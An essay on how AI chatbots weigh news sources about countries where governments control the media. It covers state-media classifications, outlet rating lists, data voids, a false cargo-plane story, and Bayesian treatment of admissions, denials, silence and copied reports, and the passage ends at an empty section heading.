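# How AI Systems Should Weigh Sources Where Authorities Control the Media

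## Who reports from a controlled country, and how their words reach an AI answer

In much of the world the government owns, funds or directs a large part of the press, and decides which foreign reporters may enter. People now ask AI systems what happened in such places. These systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large amount of text in order to produce text. For every answer, a system has to choose whose account to use. It can err equally by repeating the local authorities because they are the authorities or a Western government or newspaper because it is Western.

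In an invented case, a fire destroys a garment factory in a provincial town, and the next morning a user asks an AI system how many people died. The state broadcaster reports eleven deaths, citing the provincial emergency office. The town's privately owned paper prints the same figure, with a photograph and the factory owner's name. A channel run by exiles in another country reports forty-three, citing a hospital worker and two relatives of the missing. An international wire service (an agency such as Reuters, AP or AFP that sells reports to other outlets) writes that officials have confirmed eleven deaths and that residents speak of many more. These counts could differ without anyone lying, because the emergency office may count only the bodies it has identified, while the relatives count everyone who did not come home.

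### What each source can see and print

The state broadcaster probably has the best access to the site. Its crew can pass the police line, film the ruins and question the fire chief, but it may not be free to air everything it learns. The government pays the staff, and for Chinese journalists the censor is often the editor or the boss, as the political scientist Margaret Roberts said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017). A reporter who departs from the official line risks losing the job and, in the harsher countries, going to prison.

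Reporters on the town's paper may know more than anyone, including which shift was on and which exit the owner kept locked. But the paper depends on sales and advertising, and where officials hand out the advertising, they can put pressure on the paper without owning any of it. It may then print the street and the owner's name but leave out a death count that differs from the official one. Local reporters also live within reach of the police. In the parts of Myanmar that the military holds, domestic outlets work as instruments of state propaganda, according to Nieman Reports' *Myanmar’s Independent Media Innovates to Survive*.

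Exile media, also called diaspora media, are outlets that cover a country from abroad and are run by people from that country. Censors at home cannot stop them from publishing, but they cannot go to the scene themselves. JX Fund's *Panorama of Exiled Independent Media* (2026) counts 280 such outlets from eight countries, excluding papers written purely for emigrants and anything with ties to a state or party. JX Fund, a Berlin organisation, gives money to exile newsrooms and so has an interest in presenting them well, but it describes their methods in specific terms. Enab Baladi, a Syrian outlet, and IranWire have organised networks of citizen journalists to gather and check material. Mediazona, a Russian outlet, has worked with the BBC to identify soldiers killed in Ukraine from open sources, testimony and contact with families. This is close to the work required to answer the factory question,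 but Mediazona's project is long-running and the user is asking the next morning.

Distance makes this work harder. JX Fund describes newsrooms that, after years abroad, struggle to keep a sense of what life is like at home because few new colleagues arrive with local contacts. Reporters from Myanmar depend on encrypted messages and second-hand verification, and one of them said "I feel disconnected from the ground" in Global Voices' *Myanmar journalists across borders remain dedicated to truth despite risks* (2026). Journalists in exile also still face danger. In April 2026, attackers threw incendiary devices at the London premises of Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster, as the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reported in *3 arrested after arson attack on London-based Iran International* (2026). Such threats also weaken reporters' links with sources at home, according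 to Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2025).

Funding can also raise doubts about exile outlets. El Toque, which covers Cuba, had a budget of $970,000 in 2024, 80% of it from grants, with half coming from US sources. It laid off half its staff when the US government stopped many of those grants, according to Reuters Institute's *As grant funding dries up, exiled newsrooms are finding hope*. A death toll can be right even if a foreign government funds the outlet reporting it, but a sceptic can fairly question the funding. Iran International's funding is itself disputed. Its owner says in *Volant Media's Full Statement On CNN Arabia Article* (2022) that the company belongs to a Saudi-British citizen and has no state backing. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Iran International and the Money Behind the Narrative War*, a critical commentary, cites a 2018 *Guardian* report that the channel was funded through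 an offshore entity and a company whose director had close links to the Saudi crown prince. The channel disputed that report. If a government were funding the channel, it would be both an exile outlet and a state outlet.

The wire service has commercial reasons for caution, since it sells the same report to customers across the political spectrum. Some of those customers are state agencies. Bangladesh's BSS, for example, subscribes to AFP and exchanges news with Xinhua, the Chinese state agency, according to Lingua Sinica. The wire's correspondent may be in the capital, hours from the fire, and works on an accreditation that a ministry can withdraw. She may write what she likes, but by deadline she can vouch mostly for what she can attribute to someone, which is why so much agency copy from such countries consists of what officials said.

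### Which outlets count as state media

State media are outlets that a government owns, funds or directs editorially. A public broadcaster with real editorial independence is not state media, so checking who owns an outlet is not enough to classify it. In *The State Media Matrix*, State Media Monitor, a research project that classifies state-linked outlets worldwide, applies three tests: whether direct state support makes up at least half the annual budget, whether the government holds a majority stake or fills most board seats on political grounds, and whether journalists can decide coverage independently. The third test is the hardest to apply.

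These tests yield seven models, which *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) defines. The examples below come from that study and from two regional surveys that State Media Monitor published in 2026, *State and Public Media in Asia in 2026* and *State and Public Media in the Middle East and North Africa*.

| Model | State hold on funding | State hold on governance | State control of coverage | Example |
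|---|---|---|---|---|
| State controlled | yes | yes | yes | TVRI, Indonesia |
| Captured public | often not established | yes | yes | Sky News Arabia, UAE |
| Captured private | often, through contracts or advertising | no formal hold | yes | Tasnim, Iran |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | yes | yes | no | Central News Agency, Taiwan |
| Independent, state-funded | yes | no | no | Teleradio-Moldova (2025) |
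| Independent, state-managed | no | yes | no | NHK, Japan |
| Independent public | no | no | no | KBS, South Korea |

Captured private outlets such as Tasnim count as state media even though no ministry owns them, because people tied to the state direct what they publish. State Media Monitor uses the label only where that control is persistent and systemic. A town paper that drops one story for fear of losing an advertiser is a private outlet under pressure, but it still makes most of its own editorial decisions.

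The November 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *Global Study* lists 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and classifies 493 of them (83.8%) as controlled or captured. The list excludes private outlets with no tie to a state, so the percentage does not describe the press as a whole. Not all controlled outlets are in autocracies. Dragomir and Jasin reclassified a US outlet as state-controlled in 2025, after the Trump administration took direct charge of the agency that oversees Voice of America.

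The labels need to be read carefully. Fifteen Asian organisations, mostly in Vietnam and China, went from "state controlled" to "captured public" in 2026, which State Media Monitor attributes largely to better financial records, not looser control. Indonesia's TVRI, by contrast, did change. It gained an independent rating in 2025 and lost it a year later. A label can also be too coarse for a particular question. State Media Monitor says Qatar's Al Jazeera has real journalistic weight abroad, but that its ownership, financing and red lines keep it aligned with its government's priorities. That alignment would matter much more for a report on a factory fire in Qatar than for one on a fire in Peru.

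### Censorship, flooding and closed doors

Roberts divides China's censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishment or the threat of it, mainly for people with an audience, such as journalists and activists. Friction means making information take more time or effort to reach. Social media companies delete posts and filter keywords, so a neighbour's video of the burning factory might stay up for an hour, and most of the town would never learn it existed. The Great Firewall also blocks selected foreign websites. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round the Firewall by routing a connection through another country, but surveys that Roberts cited found that only 3–5% of urban residents used one, and that about half of internet users did not know the Firewall existed. Those figures are roughly a decade old.

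A foreign correspondent who arrives the next day finds fewer posts to follow up and fewer people willing to talk. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (FCCC) surveyed 89 correspondents in February and March 2026 for its *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 77% said that sources had declined interviews because they had no permission to speak to foreign media, and almost a third said that sources had faced questioning or other repercussions after speaking. These correspondents' own accounts are good evidence that witnesses are hard to reach, but they don't show how many stories were wrong as a result.

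Authorities flood the media by adding content. Roberts and her co-authors estimated that government workers in China post about 448 million distracting social media messages a year under false names, with bursts around crises. The authorities also instruct newspapers to coordinate their articles during major meetings and sensitive periods. News text that a state scripts or selects is state-coordinated media, even when a privately owned paper prints it. So the town paper's fire story may be state-coordinated even though the paper is not state media.

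News agencies carry approved text abroad. Dragomir and Jasin describe six South-East Asian countries deepening partnerships with Xinhua and other Chinese state media, including joint news content. The Russian state agency TASS claims partnerships with 200 outlets in 114 countries, according to *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate* (2026), a study by the US think tank ISW. A foreign newsroom with nobody near the fire will often run what the agencies send. The figure of eleven can then appear in ten papers in ten countries, even though it comes from a single office's count.

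Governments can also keep reporters away altogether. China's rules for foreign media, reproduced by a US congressional commission in *Regulations of the People's Republic of China Concerning Reporting Activities* (2008), require Foreign Ministry approval for every bureau and resident correspondent. Article 18 lets foreign offices hire Chinese citizens for "auxiliary work", through organisations that the authorities designate. A Chinese colleague who speaks the local dialect is therefore officially an assistant, and stays in the country when the correspondent leaves. Four in ten respondents to the FCCC survey said that their local staff had experienced harassment or intimidation. In an April statement, FCCC (2026) also protested against temporary detentions, a visa revocation and exclusion from official events.

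Imprisoning reporters removes them more thoroughly. CPJ counted 330 journalists behind bars on 1 December 2025 in *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026). China held the most (50), followed by Myanmar (30), Israel (29 Palestinians), Russia and Belarus. Israel has also prevented outside media from entering Gaza independently, so foreign newsrooms depend on Palestinian journalists who risk being arrested or killed.

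Authorities can obstruct reporting without arresting anyone by shutting down the internet. In *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026), the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number yet. Myanmar alone had at least 95. At least 70 shutdowns coincided with grave human rights abuses, the events for which outsiders most need a count. Authorities also cut satellite internet, the obvious way around a shutdown, 14 times, up from four the year before. Mishra (2026) reported for the UN's news service that shutdowns continued into 2026. They hurt exile outlets most, because these outlets rely entirely on calls and messages. A wire correspondent can still drive to the town if the police allow it, and the state broadcaster stays on air.

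### From a news page to an answer

All of this reaches an AI system by three routes, and the controls bear on each of them differently.

One route is training text. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. Wording that recurs on thousands of pages therefore tends to influence the model more than wording that appears on three. Developers filter out many duplicates, but a rewritten agency story is harder to catch than an exact copy. Flooding the web with one account therefore adds to that account's influence, while censorship keeps other accounts out, because a post deleted before anyone copies it never enters the collection. Training stops at some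 date, so the collection also lacks reports of last night's fire. The model has still learned from older reports on fires in that country, and if most of those came from the state agency, its default account of such events will lean on the agency's.

To answer questions about recent events, most systems use retrieval-augmented answering, which means they draw on documents fetched at the time of the question as well as on what the model learned in training. The system turns the question into a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links. A source can drop out at any of these steps. A query in English may miss the town paper. The exile channel may have published only a video, or its site may block automated readers. The state news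 agency is easy to find because it publishes free text in a dozen languages within the hour.

The remaining route is the developer's later training and rules. After the initial training, people or other models compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters like answers that cite well-known newspapers, the model will cite those newspapers more. Developers also write standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and they can block websites, pay publishers for access or remove topics that a government has forbidden. These choices affect how the model answers questions about the factory fire, even if nobody at the company considered such a case.

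A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so that poor ones dominate search results. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media circulated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on a Ukrainian city. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. But the only Jepp Hansen previously found online was an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, so a search for the name led to the fabrication, and several chatbots repeated it. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a product against false claims, and no doubt chose a striking example. Still, the same problem arises with a fire in a provincial town, because hardly anyone has written about the place before and the state agency may be the first to do so at length.

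A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. A system that retrieves death tolls of both "eleven" and "forty-three" the morning after the fire has the first kind of conflict. Suppose a court finds a year later that thirty-eight people died. By then, a newer model may have learned "eleven" from hundreds of copies of the early story, and when the system retrieves the court's finding, that single page would contradict what the model learned.

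There are four main views on what the system should do. It could rate each outlet on its ownership and record, and use the number from the highest-rated one. It could weigh the claim itself by estimating how likely the exile channel would be to report forty-three deaths if only eleven people had died. It could report who gives each number and on what basis, and let the user decide. Or it could follow the country's own sources and law, and answer eleven.

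## The case for rating each outlet

An outlet that checked its facts and printed corrections last year will probably do the same this year, since it still has much the same staff and owner. Rating outlets rests on the premise that "journalistic standards differ systematically across news domains" (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023, *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*), where a domain is a site's web address. If that is right, past accuracy is evidence about a story that nobody has checked yet. An AI system that cannot phone the hospital on the morning after the factory fire can still take into account which of its sources have misled people before.

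Ratings also take little effort to apply. Fact-checkers review only a small fraction of what people post each day, whereas a rater assesses an outlet once and the score covers every page on its site. A system that retrieves twenty pages needs only twenty look-ups, and a developer can build the scores into the retrieval step.

Perhaps the best argument for a published list is that models rate outlets anyway. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, found that they rate a claim as more or less credible depending on the outlet it seems to come from. The credibility they assign to outlets correlates with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating website, though the study also reports miscalibrations and covers only eight outlets. A developer who doesn't use a list may therefore still have a model that rates outlets, but no outlet can look up its rating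 or appeal against it.

### How the main lists work

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine pass-or-fail tests, worth 100 points in total, that the company's journalists apply to each news site. A site earns 22 points for avoiding significant levels of false or egregiously misleading content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion earn 12.5 points each, and headlines that match the story earn 10. The other 25 points are for disclosing the owner and funders (7.5), advertising (7.5), who is in charge (5) and who wrote what (5). NewsGuard calls a site "Generally Credible" if it scores 75 to 99 and unreliable if it scores below 60. It asks a site for comment before publishing a failing mark, and says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices in the process.

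In a controlled country, the disclosure tests can favor state media over exile media. A state broadcaster can name its owner, director and presenters without risk, and so collect most of the disclosure points. An exile site may hide the names of its donors, editor and reporters to protect people at home, and it would lose 17.5 points for doing so. NewsGuard calls it a weakness of its system that, where journalists are in danger, an otherwise excellent site that withholds bylines gets 95 instead of 100. But accuracy counts for more than disclosure. A broadcaster that failed the two heaviest tests would score at most 60, and it would probably fail the test on corrections too.

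The rater has a harder time finding out what was false. NewsGuard may fail a government-owned outlet that accurately but uncritically quotes its owner's false claims, so the state broadcaster could lose 22 points for habitually repeating counts like the emergency office's. But somebody first has to show that the counts were false. Where the police keep reporters away, perhaps nobody ever does, and the outlet gets a higher score than it deserves.

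Media Bias/Fact Check rates political bias and factual reporting separately. Its reviewers read several headlines and stories and then judge the whole domain, according to *Decoding the News Media Diet of Disinformation Spreaders*. On its ten-point factual scale, higher scores are worse, the opposite of NewsGuard's. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low" factual reporting.

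Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, started the Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies news outlets' procedures. An outlet answers published questions about its ownership, editorial rules and corrections, and an outside auditor checks the answers. The certificate does not cover whether the outlet's stories are true.

Wikipedia's list comes from argument among volunteers. Editors of the English edition debate a source in public, sometimes in a formal "request for comment", and record the outcome in Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, usually called the perennial sources list. A "generally reliable" source has a reputation for accuracy. "No consensus" means that editors disagree or attach conditions, and "generally unreliable" sources should normally stay out of articles. Editors can also "deprecate" a source, which generally prohibits its use for facts. A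 June 2025 copy of the list has these entries:

| Outlet | Class | Limits and caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, China | No consensus on a single label | Reliable for facts except where Beijing may have a reason for propaganda |
| TASS, Russia | Generally unreliable | Reliable for quoting the Kremlin and its allies |
| RT, Russia | Deprecated | Editors cite false or fabricated information |
| Press TV, Iran | Deprecated | Editors cite disinformation and conspiracy theories |
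| Anadolu, Turkey | No consensus on general topics | Generally unreliable on controversial topics and international politics |
| Al Jazeera, Qatar | Generally reliable | Most editors see bias on the Arab–Israeli conflict and on Qatar's own interests |
| Radio Free Asia, US-funded | Generally reliable | Editors may name it and its funding in the text on charged topics |
| Reuters, AP and AFP | Generally reliable | The rating also covers their reports when other outlets reprint them |

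Editors have also argued over Iran International. In January 2026 the channel, relaying an outside report on Wikipedia editing, wrote that a newly created account had challenged the reliability of both the channel and *The Sunday Times* on the discussion page for an article about the Iranian protests. A public list attracts disputes like this, which are slow and bad-tempered, but which anyone can read.

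NewsGuard's list is less open. Its criteria are public, but the database is proprietary, and the company allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five example scores. An outsider who wants to check a system built on NewsGuard's scores needs the company's cooperation.

### How far the raters agree

Different raters partly agree about outlets, which we would not expect if ratings were just the raters' opinions. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the company Ad Fontes Media and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

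The team then estimated the missing scores statistically and combined the sets, excluding NewsGuard's, into one rating for each of 11,520 domains. A single underlying dimension explained 68% of the variation in scores. On that scale, Reuters scored 1.00, AFP 0.95, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, at the bottom, 0.00.

This is decent evidence that raters are measuring something real, but it has limits. Some of the six sets overlap because of how they were built. One of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low, and another compiles lists from several organisations. Agreement on ranking also doesn't mean agreement on where to set a cut-off. At 0.60, 80% of the fact-checkers' domains would fall below the cut-off but only 29% of Ad Fontes' would, partly because the two had rated different sites. Scores for a single outlet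 can also differ widely, as with Common Dreams, a US site that got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

Nearly all the sites that the study prints as examples are American or British. Telling a careful exile channel from a careless one is harder than telling Reuters from Natural News, and the study gives no separate results for outlets in controlled countries. Two lists also conflict on the *Epoch Times*, which writes a great deal about China. NewsGuard gave it 75 in June 2025, while Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, a supplement to the perennial list, classes it as unreliable because of its bias towards Falun Gong, the religious movement that Beijing bans.

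### Outlets that nobody has rated

The town paper in the factory example almost certainly has no rating. The perennial list includes only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed. The new page patrol source guide accepts weaker evidence and is meant to cover the world by region, but an older copy contains little useful information on some countries. Cameroon has one entry, a site that a single editor defended. Ethiopia's one entry is an outlet that editors trust only for its own perspective. Zambia's is the *Zambia Daily Mail*, which editors discussed without reaching a clear result. Nigeria has about 25 entries, but many are gossip blogs.

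A system that prefers rated outlets to unrated ones would therefore drop the paper whose reporter knows which exit was locked. It would rely on the foreign press instead, even if nobody at the company decided that foreign reporters know more about the town.

Defenders of ratings can reply that thin coverage is a reason to rate more outlets, and that language models could do the rating. Yang and Menczer argued in 2023 that language models can rate the credibility of news outlets, and in 2025 they examined the accuracy and political bias of such ratings. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had models rate 2,302 outlets for reliability and political orientation, and compared the results with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check to see whether the models rely on similar principles or their own strategies.

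These comparisons use the existing lists as the answer key, so a model can do well by reproducing verdicts from its training data, where Wikipedia's list and discussions of the others are easy to find. There is no answer key for the town paper, and a model that has read almost nothing about it can base a rating on little besides its country or owner. State Media Monitor's classification would help a bit, but it measures who controls an outlet, not how often the outlet is right.

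### One score for many topics

Suppose a state broadcaster runs 1,000 reports a year. Of these, 950 concern sport, weather and new roads, and all are correct. The other 50 touch on government failures, and half are false. The broadcaster is 97.5% accurate overall, but its report on a fire in a factory that officials had certified as safe is as likely to be false as true.

Wikipedia's editors answer this objection by giving an outlet different ratings for different kinds of coverage, as they do for Xinhua, Anadolu and several others. They accept Singapore's *Straits Times* as long as the Singapore government is not involved in its coverage. They accept Sixth Tone, from a government-controlled Shanghai publisher, on Chinese society and culture but not on politics. This improves on giving each domain one score, and it fits how controlled media work, since a censor has little reason to falsify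 a football result.

But someone then has to decide which side of the line a story falls on. A factory fire looks like local news until an inspector turns out to have taken a bribe. An AI system cannot settle that from a list, so it has to examine the story and ask who would gain from a low casualty count. At that point it is already doing much of the work of weighing each claim, which is the rival approach.

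Republished text makes the problem worse. Lin and colleagues point out that poor sites often reproduce Associated Press copy, so their content is not always inaccurate. Conversely, a respectable paper can carry unreliable content when it prints a state agency's text. Wikipedia's editors sensibly judge syndicated material by its original publisher, a rule the list applies to Yahoo News. But the rule works only if the paper labels the text, so it fails when the town paper prints state-coordinated copy under a staff byline.

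Even a perfect rating can mislead when the outlet is quoting someone. Of the four sources on the fire, the wire service would probably rank highest, but it got its death toll of eleven from officials. The wire service's record makes it very likely that officials gave that figure, but it is much weaker evidence that eleven people died. A system that takes the number from the highest-rated outlet would be treating the emergency office's figure as if it were as reliable as the wire service's own reporting.

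### The raters' own interests

NewsGuard's *Israel-Iran War* page advertises the company's product for AI developers as protection against "being infected by Iranian, Russian and Chinese false claims". That product gives the company a commercial reason to find falsehoods from those three governments and less reason to look for American or British ones, though this does not prove its scores are skewed. Researchers also use Media Bias/Fact Check, which *Brand-as-Memory* describes as contested and Anglophone-centric. Wikipedia's editors question the methodology of another rater, Ad Fontes, and class it as generally unreliable. They have reached no consensus on AllSides, which also rates media bias.

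Wikipedia does not sell scores, but anyone with enough time can put pressure on it. The Jerusalem Post described editors introducing outlets affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards as "reliable sources". Other publications could then cite the Wikipedia article, making the outlets' claims look better supported than they were. Each language edition also sets its own standards, and the Persian one relies heavily on Iranian state media.

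NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, since printing corrections is neither left-wing nor right-wing. Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reported a study that gives this some support. It found no bias against conservative outlets in the company's scores over time. A researcher explained that smaller partisan sites scored lower because they tend to lack editorial and transparency practices. But this result concerns political leaning, and a rater that treats left and right fairly at home can still trust its own country's press too much.

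Wikipedia offers better, though mixed, evidence on national bias. In 2024 editors deprecated the US government's own Radio y Televisión Martí, which broadcasts to Cuba, for poor editorial controls and propaganda. The list also attaches conditions to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, another US-funded broadcaster. So the editors do not simply favour Western governments' outlets. But the June 2025 copy still rated Voice of America "generally reliable", based on discussions up to 2024, before the Trump administration took over its parent agency, though editors did note worries about its independence. A cautious developer should want that rating reviewed at once, just as they would if a government in Asia had taken over a broadcaster's parent agency.

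Using several lists whose makers have different interests would reduce the problem, but it would not remove a bias that all the lists share. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own combined rating.

### The cargo plane claim

In June 2025 several well-rated outlets spread a false story about China and Iran. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*, by Charlene Lin, traced the story to 14 June, when anonymous accounts on X posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 with a plane icon above Iran. The accounts claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown there in secret. The flight in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline holds a minority stake. One post, from a pro-Iran commentator in Florida, drew 688,300 views.

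Cargolux denied on 15 June that any of its flights used Iranian airspace, according to Chronicle.lu. Two days later *The Telegraph*, which had a NewsGuard score of 75, reported the claim. The Australian site News.com.au, which had a perfect score of 100, repeated it, citing *The Telegraph*, and the *Epoch Times* repeated it too. Apparently none of the three had issued a correction by 23 June, though *The Telegraph* had added more flight data and the airline's denial.

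On 20 June NewsGuard asked eleven leading chatbots whether the flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran. Six, including Meta's chatbot and China's DeepSeek, repeated the claim as fact. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that this was the most widely repeated falsehood in the company's regular audit that month. Across all the claims in that audit, the chatbots gave false information in 94 of 330 answers. The audit tested the chatbots of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

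Defenders of ratings can fairly say that one bad story doesn't refute them. A score describes an outlet's general practice, and NewsGuard's most heavily weighted test allows for occasional serious errors, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that every story is true. But a system using the scores would have found the claim in three outlets rated 75 or higher and raised its confidence with each, although one was citing another and none offered independent confirmation. The airline's denial was on a company website, which probably had no score. A rule requiring chatbots to block state media would not have stopped the error either, because it came from Western outlets and went against Beijing and Tehran.

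To show that the story was false, NewsGuard compared the flight numbers in the screenshots with the planes' recorded routes. None of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24's communications director told NewsGuard that the map had drawn an estimated route after the site lost data for the plane. NewsGuard did not use the outlets' scores in this work. Its *FAQ* describes a separate feed of individual false claims, with the evidence against each, which the company keeps alongside its outlet ratings.

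## The case for weighing each claim

People who favour weighing each claim want an AI system to examine the report itself whenever it can, as NewsGuard did with the cargo plane story. They think an outlet can deserve trust on one story and not on the next. The system would check what the source could know, what it gains by making the claim, and whether it copied someone else.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a driver who rests in a parked car with closed eyes and hears a man nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the man until looking up and seeing that he is blindfolded. The man may be honest, but he can't know the makes and colours he is calling out.

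Asking what a source could know often shows that it could know only part of what it reports. In the factory example, the hospital worker cited by the exile channel can count the bodies that reached one hospital, but not the people who never left the factory.

### How far a report should move the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells the system how much to change its mind. In odds form, the rule is:

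odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the claim is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75%. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, the report leaves the odds unchanged, however good the outlet.

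Suppose the claim is "more than thirty people died in the fire" and the system starts by giving it a 50% probability. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the system sees | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine official denial | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| An official admission | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 95% |
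| One ordinary report that supports the claim | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Five such reports, all independent | 0.6⁵ | 0.2⁵ | 243 | 99.6% |
| Five such reports, all copied from one script | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Silence from a ministry that usually rebuts such stories | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

The denial barely matters, because this government would deny the deaths whether or not they happened. A denial would support the claim only if the government denied true stories more often than false ones.

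Admissions are rare in both columns, but twenty times rarer when there is nothing to admit. The same ministry could issue both the denial and the admission, and a single rating for the ministry would give them equal weight.

### Admissions and denials

A statement against interest damages the party making it, so it is less likely to be invented. Courts have long used this idea. *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986) is the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the mining of its ports and attacks on its oil installations. The United States had withdrawn from the case, ministers on the two sides had given conflicting sworn accounts, and much of the remaining material came from newspapers.

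The judges held that courts generally give extra credit to testimony from a witness with nothing to gain or lose and to whatever a party says against its own interest. They accepted the ministers' evidence where it hurt their own governments or where nobody disputed it, and treated the rest "with great reserve". They applied this rule to both governments.

The case also includes an official denial from a democracy. In a television interview in May 1984, President Reagan said that Nicaraguan rebels had planted homemade mines in the harbours. The International Court of Justice found that the president had authorised a US agency to mine the ports, and that people paid by that agency had laid mines there, though rebels may have laid others on their own. A system that discounts routine denials from Beijing or Tehran should discount those from Washington for the same reason.

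An admission supports only what the speaker admits. When the emergency office says that eleven people died, the statement is strong evidence that at least eleven died, because the admission is embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence that no more than eleven died, because the office has an interest in keeping the count low. Officials who announce a death toll are often admitting some deaths while denying that there were more, which matters for disputes such as the one over the Iranian death toll of January 2026.

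Some apparent confessions benefit the person who makes them. In the Nicaragua case, a former rebel leader swore that the CIA had told his organisation to claim responsibility for attacks it had not carried out. The judges thought his evidence on the attacks was probably hearsay. But if he was right, the rebels' claim protected their sponsor, and an AI system that treated it as a statement against interest would have blamed the wrong people.

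### When silence is evidence

The ministry's silence has a likelihood ratio, like any other observation. In the table, the ministry rebuts nine out of ten false stories of this kind but only half of the true ones. It usually rebuts the false ones with a tour of the site or a list of names. So when it says nothing for three days after the exile channel reports forty-three deaths, the odds that the report is true rise to 5 to 1.

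The Nicaragua judgment uses silence similarly. Nine days after an attack on oil tanks at the port of Corinto, a reporter asked Reagan about CIA involvement, and he refused to comment on specific operations. Given the context, the judges treated his refusal as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not as proof that its personnel took part directly. They also noted that they knew of no US denial after *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from what it called a classified CIA memorandum listing several of the attacks. In both instances the silent party had heard the accusation and was free to answer it.

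Silence from a controlled press is weak evidence against a claim. Suppose the town paper were free and would report a toll above thirty 95 times in 100. If it printed no such report, its silence would count 20 to 1 against the claim. Now suppose that a censor stops nine out of ten such stories. The paper would be silent about 90% of the time if the claim were true and always if it were false, a ratio of 0.9, so its silence would be almost no evidence. The same is true of silence from the whole town after an internet shutdown. A lack of confirmation from local outlets is a reason for doubt in a country with a free press, such as Denmark, but an AI system should not treat it as one where the press is controlled.

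### Copies and independent reports

Two reports are independent if, given the facts, neither makes the other more likely. Five reporters who each found their own witnesses come close to this, but five papers that printed the same agency text should get the ratio of a single report. The International Court of Justice has warned that widespread press reports may turn out to have one source and are then worth no more than that source. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two such stories that spread across the web, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. A model with a repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once, would count every copy as separate evidence.

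Goldman explains why copies add nothing, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In the factory case, suppose the state agency reports eleven deaths and the town paper then reports the same. The ratio for the two reports together is the agency's ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that the paper follows the agency when the agency is right, divided by the probability that it does so when the agency is wrong. If the paper prints everything the agency sends, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and the paper's report adds nothing. The same is true of a paper that prints only 40% of agency copy, provided it is as likely to print false copy as true copy. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

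In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. It does seem wrong to dismiss everyone who repeats others, but Goldman's own formula allows some of them to add evidence. For example, an editor who drops agency copy when her own reporter objects might print it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Under the formula, her printing a story multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5. Goldman also accepts that someone who has checked another person's reasoning adds evidence. The system therefore needs to know whether the paper ever refuses a false story, which an outsider will often struggle to find out.

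Small details can help a system tell independent witnesses from copied reports. Some results seem to show that two independent testimonies can't support a claim together if neither supports it alone. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that those results don't apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details. If a relative and a hospital worker who have never met both mention a padlock on the east stairwell, the match is unlikely to be chance. But copied reports share incidental details too, so the match helps only if the system can rule out contact between the two sources.

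### Judging the claim and the source together

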